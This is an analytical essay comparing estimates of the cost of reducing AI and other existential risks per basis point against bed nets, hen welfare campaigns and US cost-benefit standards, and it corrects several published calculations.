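In a companion study, Laura Duffy, also at Rethink Priorities, avoided the problem by counting only the next 120 to 180 years. Duffy examined whether work on existential risk still beats other causes over that period if the population and quality of life stay much as they are.

The study tests twelve versions of a $100 million project. They differ in the chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it isn't, and the amount of risk a success removes. The table below shows seven of them, with the expected risk reduction converted to a price. The last column compares each project with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets and saves about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000 in Duffy's model.

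| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Duffy's label | Basis points removed per $1 billion | Cost per basis point | Multiple of the malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | Extremely plausible | 0.15 | $6.7 billion | 0.7 |
| 90% | 90% | Plausible | 1.6 | $625 million | 10 |
| 90% | 55% | Plausible | 1.5 | $667 million | 10 |
| 20% | 55% | Possible | 6.9 | $145 million | 42 |
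| 90% | 90% | Possible | 7.2 | $139 million | 44 |
| 90% | 90% | Implausible | 72 | $14 million | 450 |
| 90% | 90% | Implausible | 567 | $1.8 million | 3,500 |

For a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the expected number of years saved, a project has to remove more than 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as the malaria charity. That is about $667 million per basis point.

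The threshold is easy to check. With 8 billion people and 150 years, removing one basis point of risk saves 120 million years of life. A project that removes 1.5 basis points for $1 billion saves 180 years per $1,000, a little over nine times the malaria charity's figure. The same multiplication comes within about 10% of the simulated result in ten of the twelve scenarios. For a risk-neutral donor with this horizon, the simulation therefore adds little to the expected number of basis points removed, which is itself an assumption.

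Most of Zhang's proposed funding range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point would pass this test. A project costing $1 billion per basis point would still save about six times as many years of life per dollar as bed nets.

Duffy's labels conflict with many of the estimates in earlier sections. The scenarios Duffy labelled implausible correspond to $1.8 million to $18 million per basis point, and the 2023 workforce models gave $0.7 million to $20 million with ten-year careers. Duffy gave each scenario points for optimistic assumptions, and a large reduction per billion dollars added the most points. According to Clatterbuck, researchers in surveys typically estimate that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point.

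The favourable end of that range is also the strict end of Zhang's funding bar, and Duffy cites the cost per life that Lifland calculated from that bar. So at least some of the earlier figures Duffy considered are weak evidence that a cheaper project is implausible.

### Chickens and shrimp

Animal charities are harder to beat than bed nets in this study. To compare them, Duffy multiplied the number of animals a campaign helps by the chance that the species is sentient and by its "welfare range", or how intense its pleasures and pains can be compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities' work suggests an average welfare range of 0.29 for a hen, if hens are sentient. Duffy also tried much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.04.

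The last column below uses 120 million years per basis point to calculate the cost at which risk reduction would do equally well.

| Use of the money | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Matching price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical project) | 1,471 | $82 million |
| Campaigns to free hens from cages | 1,132 | $106 million |
| The same hen campaigns, low welfare range | 73 | $1.6 billion |
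| Malaria nets | 19.1 | $6.3 billion |
| The same shrimp project, low welfare range | 18.5 | $6.5 billion |

With the higher welfare ranges, hen campaigns do more good than every scenario that Duffy considered plausible or possible. Only the most extreme scenario, at $1.8 million per basis point, does more than ten times as much good as hen campaigns. With the low welfare ranges, several existential-risk projects do more good than hen campaigns, but most of the ordinary ones are still within a factor of ten of them.

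The comparison therefore depends as much on a donor's view of hens as on their view of AI. A donor who accepts the higher welfare ranges and Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point would still find AI safety research about four times as cost-effective as hen welfare work. At Zhang's price of $100 million, the two would be nearly equal. Counting later generations would favour the research further.

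### What risk aversion changes

A donor may dislike the risk of spending $100 million for nothing or making extinction more likely. Duffy modelled several such attitudes, and they don't all shift the ranking in the same direction.

Some donors want their own money to make a positive difference and give extra weight to cases in which it does nothing or does harm. Even a slight aversion to these outcomes makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects whose effects are 90% likely to be good remain worthwhile at low to moderate levels of aversion, but most of the plausible ones lose their tenfold lead over the malaria charity.

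Duffy relied on intuition and a Twitter poll to set a "moderate" level of risk aversion. The poll offered a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would gamble at any chance above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5% before they would gamble.

A simpler calculation than Duffy's shows why the split between help and harm matters. Suppose a project that backfires does 40% as much harm as it would have done good. If its effects are 55% likely to be good, a donor who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit is about indifferent between funding the project and doing nothing. If they are 90% likely to be good, the donor would have to weigh harm more than 22 times as heavily to be indifferent. For the model's default AI projects, the break-even weight is about 8.

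Other donors may see a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit even if no catastrophe would have happened, and dislike only the uncertainty about whether the project lowers it. Existential-risk work fares better under this attitude, and projects that are 90% likely to have an effect, with 90% of those effects good, keep most of their value. But at the higher level of aversion Duffy tested, only two of the scenarios not labelled implausible still do more good than bed nets, and they cost about $313 million and $139 million per basis point.

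The ranking moves the other way for a donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst states of the world. Extinction is one of those states, so work to prevent it compares better with bed nets, though not by enough to overturn the results for hens. If the donor is also averse to uncertainty about a project's effects, the riskiest projects can look harmful again.

This last attitude seems the most natural for someone who cares about the outcome for the world. The people saved care little whose grant made the difference, and a foundation that makes hundreds of grants can expect most of them to achieve nothing. The chance of harm is more troubling, because it doesn't average out over more grants of the same kind if they all share the same mistake. Clatterbuck concludes that the chance of backfiring is extremely important for projects with realistic effects, whereas a project that removes far more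 risk can withstand a fairly high chance of backfiring.

### A published conversion that is wrong by a factor of 83

Sempere's 2026 review of funding thresholds uses the model's AI megaproject to estimate the cost of reducing existential risk. It gives the default as a 0.6% reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

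The 0.6% and the $8 billion to $20 billion both match a calculation that a commenter posted under the model's announcement in 2023, so the inputs were reported correctly and the mistake must be in the division. The stated prices follow only if the project removes 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points, of risk. Treating 0.6% as 0.6 would give $1.3 million to $3.3 million per basis point, so the most likely explanation is a dropped percent sign followed by rounding.

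The correction moves the megaproject from among the cheapest estimates to just above the strict end of Zhang's range. The cost implied by the defaults is probably higher still, because the 0.6% doesn't look like an absolute reduction. Rethink Priorities measures a project's effectiveness as a proportional cut in yearly risk. Someone who ran the megaproject's defaults soon after the launch also found that the project had no effect in more than 99.6% of histories, but it would have to change at least 0.6% of them to lower the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points.

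The 0.6% must be a relative cut in risk, unless the defaults changed between the two calculations. If the risk is 10%, that is a cut of six basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point. In the same run, the megaproject gained 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. If the project costs $15 billion and extinction would mean losing 8 trillion years of life, that result implies a cut of about three basis points, or $5 billion per basis point. The 0.6% also leaves out the chance that the project backfires, and including it would lower the figure by at least an eighth.

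### How far to trust the defaults

Rethink Priorities had planned to supply defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff couldn't agree on them. When a reader noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects, Rethink Priorities advised putting "very little trust" in the defaults. Much of the natural-disaster project's benefit over 1,000 years comes from preventing disasters that kill many people without ending humanity, which makes the result less surprising.

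Another commenter warned that many people would use the defaults anyway. Sempere's review uses them, although it describes them as an illustration and not a threshold.

The model's 1,000-year horizon was a compromise. One reader thought it far too short for anyone who values the distant future, and several times too long for an argument about the next few generations. Another valued humanity's survival at the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives and feared that the model would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Users can enter faster expansion and more people per star, but the model can't represent growth faster than the cube of time. It also includes only extinction and smaller catastrophes, so it leaves out the loss from a permanent dictatorship or from rule by AI systems that left people alive.

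The model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that this could reverse its conclusions. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that humanity expands quickly, which would make the future 1,000 times as valuable, and that a project's effect is 80% likely to be harmful in those worlds and 24% likely in the rest. The overall chance that the effect is harmful is still the default 30%, and a backfire still does 30% as much harm as a success does good. But the project now lowers the expected value of the future, because its effect is usually harmful in the worlds where survival is worth most. Nobody has shown that AI safety work follows this pattern, but a model that draws its inputs independently couldn't account for it.

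Ranges can also give false confidence. People have to choose upper and lower limits for inputs they know almost nothing about, and rare combinations of extreme values account for much of the result even for fairly ordinary projects. The simulation can't represent the possibility that its whole structure is wrong.

Rethink Priorities' newer Cross-Cause Prioritization model underlies Donor Compass, a tool for donors, and a Cross-Cause Fund that divides money between causes. Because many donors give through funds, the model compares funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support.

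A reader of *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* objected to a question about how much priority AI risk should receive. Donors answer with a slider that discounts every other cause, because an AI catastrophe could cut short the benefits of other work. The slider runs from 0%, for no adjustment, to 100%, if only AI work counts. The reader thought that people in a hurry might take 0% to mean that reducing AI risk has no value, and that the model should already account for the risk of losing those benefits. If it does, a donor who applies the discount counts the same risk twice.

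## What the value of lives would justify paying

Donors can compare AI safety with other uses of their money, as Duffy did with bed nets and hen campaigns, but governments more often ask whether a safety measure is worth its cost. US regulators use a standard value of about $10 million per life to decide this. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies that value to AI.

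At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, but the spending would protect the rest of a lifetime. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones cites COVID-19 as a precedent, because the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. He accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

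Jones is a Stanford economist. He has been on leave and a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, after the paper came out. This is according to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a later article.

### Jones's model

In the model, a single danger arrives after a set number of years, ten in the baseline. Until then people can spend part of their income on lowering the risk. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives. The effect of the spending can be written as

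*remaining risk = δ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]*

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at 50%. An entire year of US output therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. No data exist for φ or ξ, so he also tries a wide range of values for each.

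| Inputs | Optimal spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, and the optimum was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was low, money did little to reduce it, or both. With the other inputs at baseline, the optimum also falls to zero if either φ or ξ is cut to a fifth of its value, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

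One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. In the interview, Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline spending costs more than it is worth at the value Jones places on a life. Paying 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Even eliminating the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

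The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. All ten years of spending go towards lowering the risk, but the equation for the best amount includes only one year's cost. The published chapter by Jones probably has the same problem, because its abstract gives the same conclusion about 1% of GDP and Gilson reported the same simulation results in January 2026.

With all ten years of cost included, the optimum falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 4.9%. By a rough calculation, some spending would still be worthwhile in about 15% of the simulations. The result is very sensitive to the initial risk, however. If that risk is 10% instead of 1%, the corrected optimum is 15.8% again.

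The baseline optimum drops to zero because Jones assumes that reducing risk is very expensive. In his model, the first basis point costs about $890 billion, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figure of $10 billion and Sempere's median of $27 million for AI safety research. The next table keeps Jones's 1% risk, half of it removable, and changes only the starting price. Each basis point is valued at $330 billion, based on the US population at $10 million per life, and spending continues until the next basis point would cost more than that.

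| Cost of the first basis point | Total worth spending over ten years | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | $13 billion | 0.004% |
| $1 billion | $290 billion | 0.09% |
| $10 billion | $1.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | $6 trillion | 1.9% |
| $890 billion | Nothing | 0% |

When risk reduction is cheap, the country runs out of removable risk before it spends much, so a high value of life doesn't by itself justify a large budget. At $27 million for the first basis point, the best budget is $1.3 billion a year, not far above what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. A 10% risk would make every total in the table ten times larger. Jones is probably right that the United States spends too little, but spending 1% of GDP is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or the price is in the middle of this table.

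*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If such a system had only an even chance of doing harm, the risk entered in the model would be halved.

### $330 billion or $3.5 billion

Removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 33,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation, which gives the $330 billion at $10 million per life. A similar multiplication in Zhang's 2021 forum thread gave only $3.5 billion for the whole world, because it valued about seven billion people at $5,000 each. The American figure is 94 times higher, although it covers less than a twentieth of the people.

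Neither figure is an estimated cost. The $10 million reflects what Americans will pay for their own safety, and the $5,000 is what a good health charity spends to save a life. A donor who paid $330 billion to remove one basis point of risk could instead have saved 66 million lives at $5,000 each, if the charities could use that much money. A US regulator choosing between safety measures for Americans can't normally buy malaria nets instead, so $10 million is the appropriate price.

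The higher value also limits how much growth a country should give up. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should be more comfortable with losing their economic bet on AI, since the money invested amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. At 2% growth, that is about $620 billion to $1.2 trillion. Guardrails that cost that much in lost growth would be worth it if they removed two to four basis points of risk.

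### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people, which includes some events from which humanity would recover.

From Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century. If each decade is equally dangerous, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and test it as a US agency would:

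1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a 7% annual discount reduces the value to $646 billion.
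5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even on the last figure. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction a better guess. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

With these inputs, removing a basis point of catastrophe risk is worth $65 billion, compared with the $330 billion above. The lower value of life, the survivors and the discounting account for the whole difference. The estimated cost of removing a basis point is at most $40 billion, or $8 billion with the better guess. Removing a basis point of existential risk would cost more, because some of these catastrophes would not be existential.

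The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weak step. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption clearly but adds no evidence for it. The total is also of limited use for judging AI work, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. To pass the test alone, that $10 billion would have to remove about 15 microdooms, or 0.15 basis points. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious price, it would remove 100 microdooms.

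Shulman and Thornley prefer this test partly because the usual argument from future generations demands too much of governments. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would never accept that. They expect the ordinary test to reduce risk nearly as much, because the most effective measures already pass it and each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. Their claim that the reduction would be nearly as large is a judgement, since they don't estimate how much risk would remain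 after every measure that passes the test.

Their test can still take account of citizens who care about the distant future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to improve that future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which would save few people now alive but might let survivors rebuild civilisation.

### AI risk against malaria nets

Passing a US government test is much easier than beating the best health charities. Lifland's 2022 comparison used Zhang's range for existential risk in general and also covered particular risks. He asked whether people who don't value future lives should still put existential risk first, and used the following rough costs.

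| Use of the money | Cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Global health charities | $4,500 | GiveWell |
| AI risk | $375 | An older 80,000 Hours figure for the effect of $100 million a year |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | Zhang's funding bar, which is not a measured cost |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | An optimistic adjustment of Millett and Snyder-Beattie |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | Assumed effect of spending |
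| Animal welfare | $450 (equivalent) | An especially rough comparison of species |

For the AI row, Lifland assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut a 10% risk by 1% of its size. That is $3 billion for a reduction of ten basis points, or $300 million per basis point. If the 1% had been an absolute reduction, the cost per life would have been $37.50.

The other rows are no more reliable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, combined with Ord's 3% risk, imply about $104,000 per life for pandemics. Lifland divided this by 100 because they had called their estimate conservative. He meant to assume that nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but he used $25 billion as the cost of a 1% cut instead of their $250 billion. Using $250 billion gives $12,500 per life for nuclear risk.

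Lifland concluded that existential-risk work and the alternatives were within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, too close for a strong preference unless future people count. He was responding to several essays that had treated the case for existential-risk work as obvious even without counting future people. According to one, averting a microdoom is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities, and $30 million spent on existential risk could surely do better. That implies a break-even price of $3 billion per basis point. Lifland pointed out that this is only three times the top of Zhang's range, well within the error of any such estimate.

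Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with the conclusion but thought the table still overstated the cost-effectiveness of existential-risk work. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective. But he expected funders to spend tens or hundreds of billions over the coming decades, and a new donation adds to the end of that total, where returns might be 10 to 100 times lower. If his guess is right, the cost per life in the AI row rises from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and malaria nets probably save lives for less.

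Logarithmic returns would produce Todd's factor if total spending grew from $1 billion to between $10 billion and $100 billion. The factor depends on money that funders had not yet spent in 2022, and a donor who expects the critical period to end within a few years should expect less of that money to arrive in time. Todd also illustrated the decline in returns with a much cheaper starting point. Removing one percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion now, or $100 million per basis point, while removing the next might cost more than $100 billion. Removing the first point would save lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's charities do, and removing the second only about twice as cheaply.

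Todd still thought the US government should spend more to protect its own citizens. Even $37,500 per life is far below the $10 million threshold.

### People who would die before the catastrophe

Lifland multiplied the risk by all eight billion people now alive. A commenter objected that over a century people born later will replace them, and that those who remain will be older. A late catastrophe therefore destroys much less for someone who cares only about people alive today. The table assumes that people's remaining years of life are spread evenly between 0 and 80.

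| Years until the catastrophe | Average years lost per person alive today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 30 | 16 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 80 | 0 |

If the danger is spread evenly over a century, the average loss is about 11 years, and the figure in the AI row rises from $375 to about $1,400 for the same 40 years of life. Todd's factor of ten would then raise it to $14,000. If the danger falls entirely within the next ten years, the average loss is 35 years and the objection hardly matters. The objection also weakens estimates for asteroids and other steady risks much more than estimates for AI, since many forecasters expect the danger from AI to come early.

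In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated that reducing existential risk costs roughly $10,000 per year of life saved, counting only existing people. That is more than the best health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than the cost of many treatments that rich countries fund. Shulman and Thornley cite a common US funding threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life and a British one of £20,000 to £30,000.

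The value could also move in the other direction if AI goes well. Another commenter on Lifland's post suggested that people alive now might then live for an enormously long time, in which case most of the years at stake would belong to them. Someone replied that few people value their own future in proportion to its length, since hardly anyone would accept near-certain death for a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long.

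### Counting future generations

Counting future people can raise the value of a one-basis-point cut in extinction risk without limit. In Jones's model, adding one generation the size of the present one more than triples the value of survival, because a newborn has twice as many years left to live as the average adult. Alexandrie and Eden take a figure of 10²⁴ future lives from Greaves and MacAskill, which makes one basis point worth 10²⁰ lives, compared with 800,000 if only people alive today count. Counting future people doesn't change the price per basis point or the ranking of two projects that both prevent extinction.

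It could change their ranking against everything else, and many longtermists conclude that preventing extinction must then come first. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the ethics behind this argument but question its assumption that humanity would recover its numbers after a smaller disaster. If it would not, extinction is not uniquely bad in the long run.

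Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters using a ratio: the share of all present and future lives a disaster would destroy, divided by the share of present lives it would destroy. Extinction destroys all of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population later recovers, the ratio is below 1. If the population never recovers, the ratio is 1 or more. They assume that governments care mainly about people now alive and have already divided their money so that the last dollar does equal good, by that standard, against every risk. A donor who cares about the future should then choose the risk with the highest ratio.

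Three standard models of fertility give different answers for a disaster that kills people but leaves buildings and machines standing:

- **Social norms.** If families aim for a customary number of children, a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
- **Malthus.** If natural resources limit the population, survivors have more each and raise more children until the numbers recover. Extinction is then worse than any smaller disaster, but permanently adding resources would also raise the population for good.
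- **Barro-Becker.** In this model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. A labour shortage raises wages and makes time with children more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a disaster that kills more than 13% of people leads to an even larger proportional loss in the long run.

According to *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a 2026 summary of the published chapter, the ratio in the third model peaks at just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn that this shows only that such cases could exist. They put more weight on disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion, as a nuclear war might. Wages and wealth per person then stay the same, so survivors have no economic incentive to have more children. Alexandrie adds that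 none of the three models implies a recovery in this case if natural resources shrink by the same proportion.

Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who spends $5,000 on bed nets to save one person and $40,000 to give that person an average share of the world's capital. If the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, this permanently enlarges the population, and each $100 creates 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives, about 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $100 spent on biosecurity.

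Their comparison leaves out AI. In this model, enlarging the population by 0.01% is worth as much to the long-term future as removing one basis point of extinction risk. Enlarging it that much means saving 800,000 people at $45,000 each, or $36 billion. At Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion per basis point, AI safety would still do 3.6 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. At Sempere's $27 million, it would do about 1,300 times as much. Bed nets do more good per dollar in the published comparison because the alternative is biosecurity, which costs tens of trillions of dollars per basis point on the figures Greaves and MacAskill used.

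Alexandrie and Eden don't claim their package is practical, and they doubt that any current model of fertility will hold for the very distant future. Their result also depends on governments having already balanced their spending, which Jones denies, as do Shulman and Thornley. If governments neglect AI risk, a dollar spent there can do more good than a dollar spent on another disaster with the same ratio. The 2026 summary adds that spending rarely targets disasters of only one size. Pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of both mild outbreaks and extinction, so a funder can't buy protection against losing 35% of the population separately from protection against losing everyone.

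## Average or marginal, absolute or relative

Estimates of what it costs to reduce AI risk by one basis point may differ because people disagree about AI, or only because they are measuring different things. Restating the estimates in the same terms closes some of the gaps and widens others.

### The average and the next person

In the logarithmic workforce model, the total risk that *n* people remove is proportional to ln *n*, and the next person adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*. Dividing the total by *n* gives the average effect, so

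*average effect ÷ marginal effect = ln n*

For 350 people, the ratio of the average effect to the marginal effect is 5.9. In the 2023 workforce models, the Pareto model's mean of 286 microdooms is an average effect, and the logarithmic model's 49 is a marginal one. The first figure is 5.8 times the second, close to that ratio, so the two models hardly disagree. In both, the 350 people together have removed about 10 percentage points of risk.

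The linear model's 10 microdooms is also a marginal effect, so the factor of about five between it and the logarithmic model's result is a difference in how much a newcomer is estimated to add. The highest result is almost 30 times the lowest because mixing averages with marginal effects creates a factor of six, and different assumptions multiply that by five.

Comparing an average with a marginal estimate can also hide a disagreement. Sempere's median of $27 million per basis point is an average, because it divides the AI safety community's total cost by its total effect. It is nearly forty times the comparable average from the 2023 models, $0.7 million, but less than seven times the logarithmic model's marginal cost of $4.1 million.

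A funder deciding on the next grant needs the marginal price. With logarithmic returns and 1,730 people (the midpoint of Sempere's range), the marginal price is 7.5 times the average, or about $200 million per basis point. That is within Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion, while the average price is well below it.

The conversion depends on how returns behave:

| Returns to adding people | Average ÷ marginal, 350 people | 1,100 people | 10,000 people |
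|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows with the square of the headcount | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing below 200 people, logarithmic after that | 0.56 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Linear from the first person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total grows with the square root of the headcount | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic from the first person | 5.9 | 7.0 | 9.2 |

The second row describes a young field that achieves nothing until it reaches a critical mass, perhaps because a small group has too few supervisors and nobody to check its results. If the threshold is 200 people, the ratio is ln(*n*/200), and the 351st person does 1.8 times as much as the average member so far. The average keeps rising until the field has about 540 people, after which each newcomer adds less than the average.

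An average can understate or overstate the value of a new recruit. The 5.9 also depends on starting the logarithmic curve at exactly one person, which was chosen only for convenience. Starting it at ten people gives 3.6. With a threshold of 200 people, Sempere's marginal price would be about $58 million instead of $200 million. Nobody knows where the curve starts, so converting an average into a marginal price requires a guess.

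### What "cuts the risk by 1%" means

The older 80,000 Hours figure used in Lifland's comparison amounts to claiming that spending $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in total, cuts AI risk by 1%. That could mean an absolute cut of one percentage point (100 basis points) or a relative cut of one hundredth of the existing risk.

| AI risk without the spending | Absolute reading | Price per basis point | Relative reading | Price per basis point |
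|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Falls to 0% | $30 million | Falls to 0.99% | $3 billion |
| 10% | Falls to 9% | $30 million | Falls to 9.9% | $300 million |
| 50% | Falls to 49% | $30 million | Falls to 49.5% | $60 million |

The ratio between the two prices is one divided by the risk. The distinction hardly matters to someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, but it changes the price a hundredfold for someone who puts the risk at 1%. The absolute reading also becomes implausible at low risks. If the risk is 1%, it implies that $3 billion would make AI completely safe, and if the risk is lower, it is impossible because $3 billion would remove more risk than there is.

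This is why people who disagree about the level of risk should say whether they mean an absolute or a relative reduction. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 50% expects $3 billion to cut it by 1% in relative terms, and publishes the price as $60 million per basis point. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and uses that price is assuming, probably without noticing, that $3 billion removes half of all AI risk. If the sceptic uses the 1% relative cut instead, the price is $3 billion per basis point.

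Even a relative cut may not carry over unchanged. The forecaster may have put the risk at 50% because they think the technical problem is very hard. If so, a given amount of research should solve a smaller share of it than the sceptic would expect. The safest wording gives the risk before and after, as in "from 10% to 9.9%".

80,000 Hours has used "1%" to mean both a relative reduction in risk and a reduction of one percentage point. In the organisation's older profile of AI risk, Wiblin expected doubling the field's effort to "reduce the size of the existing risk by around 1%". This is plainly a relative reduction, which makes the relative reading of the $100 million figure more likely. But in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd equates a 1% cut in a risk that could kill everyone with saving about 80 million lives. That is about 1% of everyone alive, so his 1%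 must be a percentage point.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* has the same problem. It says that the field's roughly 1,100 researchers might reduce the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on the relative cut assumed for each doubling of research. But converting a relative cut to percentage points requires multiplying it by the risk. At the default risk of 0.75% in the paper's career calculator, a reduction of 0.03 points is a 4% relative cut, and 3 points is four times all the remaining risk. At the corrected 25%, 3 points is a 12% relative cut.

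### Which years the figure covers

A price per basis point can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify how long the spending lasts. One model estimated the effects of efforts to improve powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office. A reader could not tell whether the spending was meant to last ten years or a century, so the price could be either $10 million or $1 billion per basis point. One of the people behind the model replied that the estimates covered the effect over 100 years of a single $100 million commitment to one institution, which made $10 million the intended figure. The same person warned that the absolute numbers deserved very little trust.

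The period over which the risk is measured also matters. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries, so that humanity has a 35% chance of surviving all ten. The table applies the $3 billion claim to this case.

| What the spending changes, and what the price measures | If 1% means one percentage point | If 1% means a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| This century's risk, measured over this century | $30 million | $300 million |
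| This century's risk, measured over ten centuries | $77 million | $775 million |
| Every century's risk, measured over ten centuries | $7.4 million | $77 million |

Readers who agree about AI and about what the money does in a given century can still take the same sentence to imply prices from $7.4 million to $775 million per basis point, a factor of about 100.

### Thorstad's argument

The bottom row of that table requires an action today to lower risks hundreds of years from now. Thorstad doubts that people can do this on any great scale, and the paper *High risk, low reward* works out what a cut in this century's risk alone is worth. Its simplest model has four steps:

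1. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*.
2. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century this is four centuries' worth of life, and at 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.
3. Surviving this century secures both the century itself and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v*/*r*.
4. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is *f* × *v*.

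In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, however long the future might have been. The value of an absolute cut falls as the risk rises. Removing one basis point is worth 5% of a century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but 0.05% of a century when it is 20%. A high estimate of AI risk makes each basis point look cheaper to remove, but in this model it also makes removing it less valuable.

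Thorstad applied similar corrections to the estimated cost of a biosecurity programme, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put at $18 to $50 per year of life in their model based on past wars and terrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would lower biological risk in every century of a million-year future, and that nothing else would end humanity first. If the programme lowers that risk only in its own century, and total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life, but the cost of removing a basis point of this century's risk stays the same.

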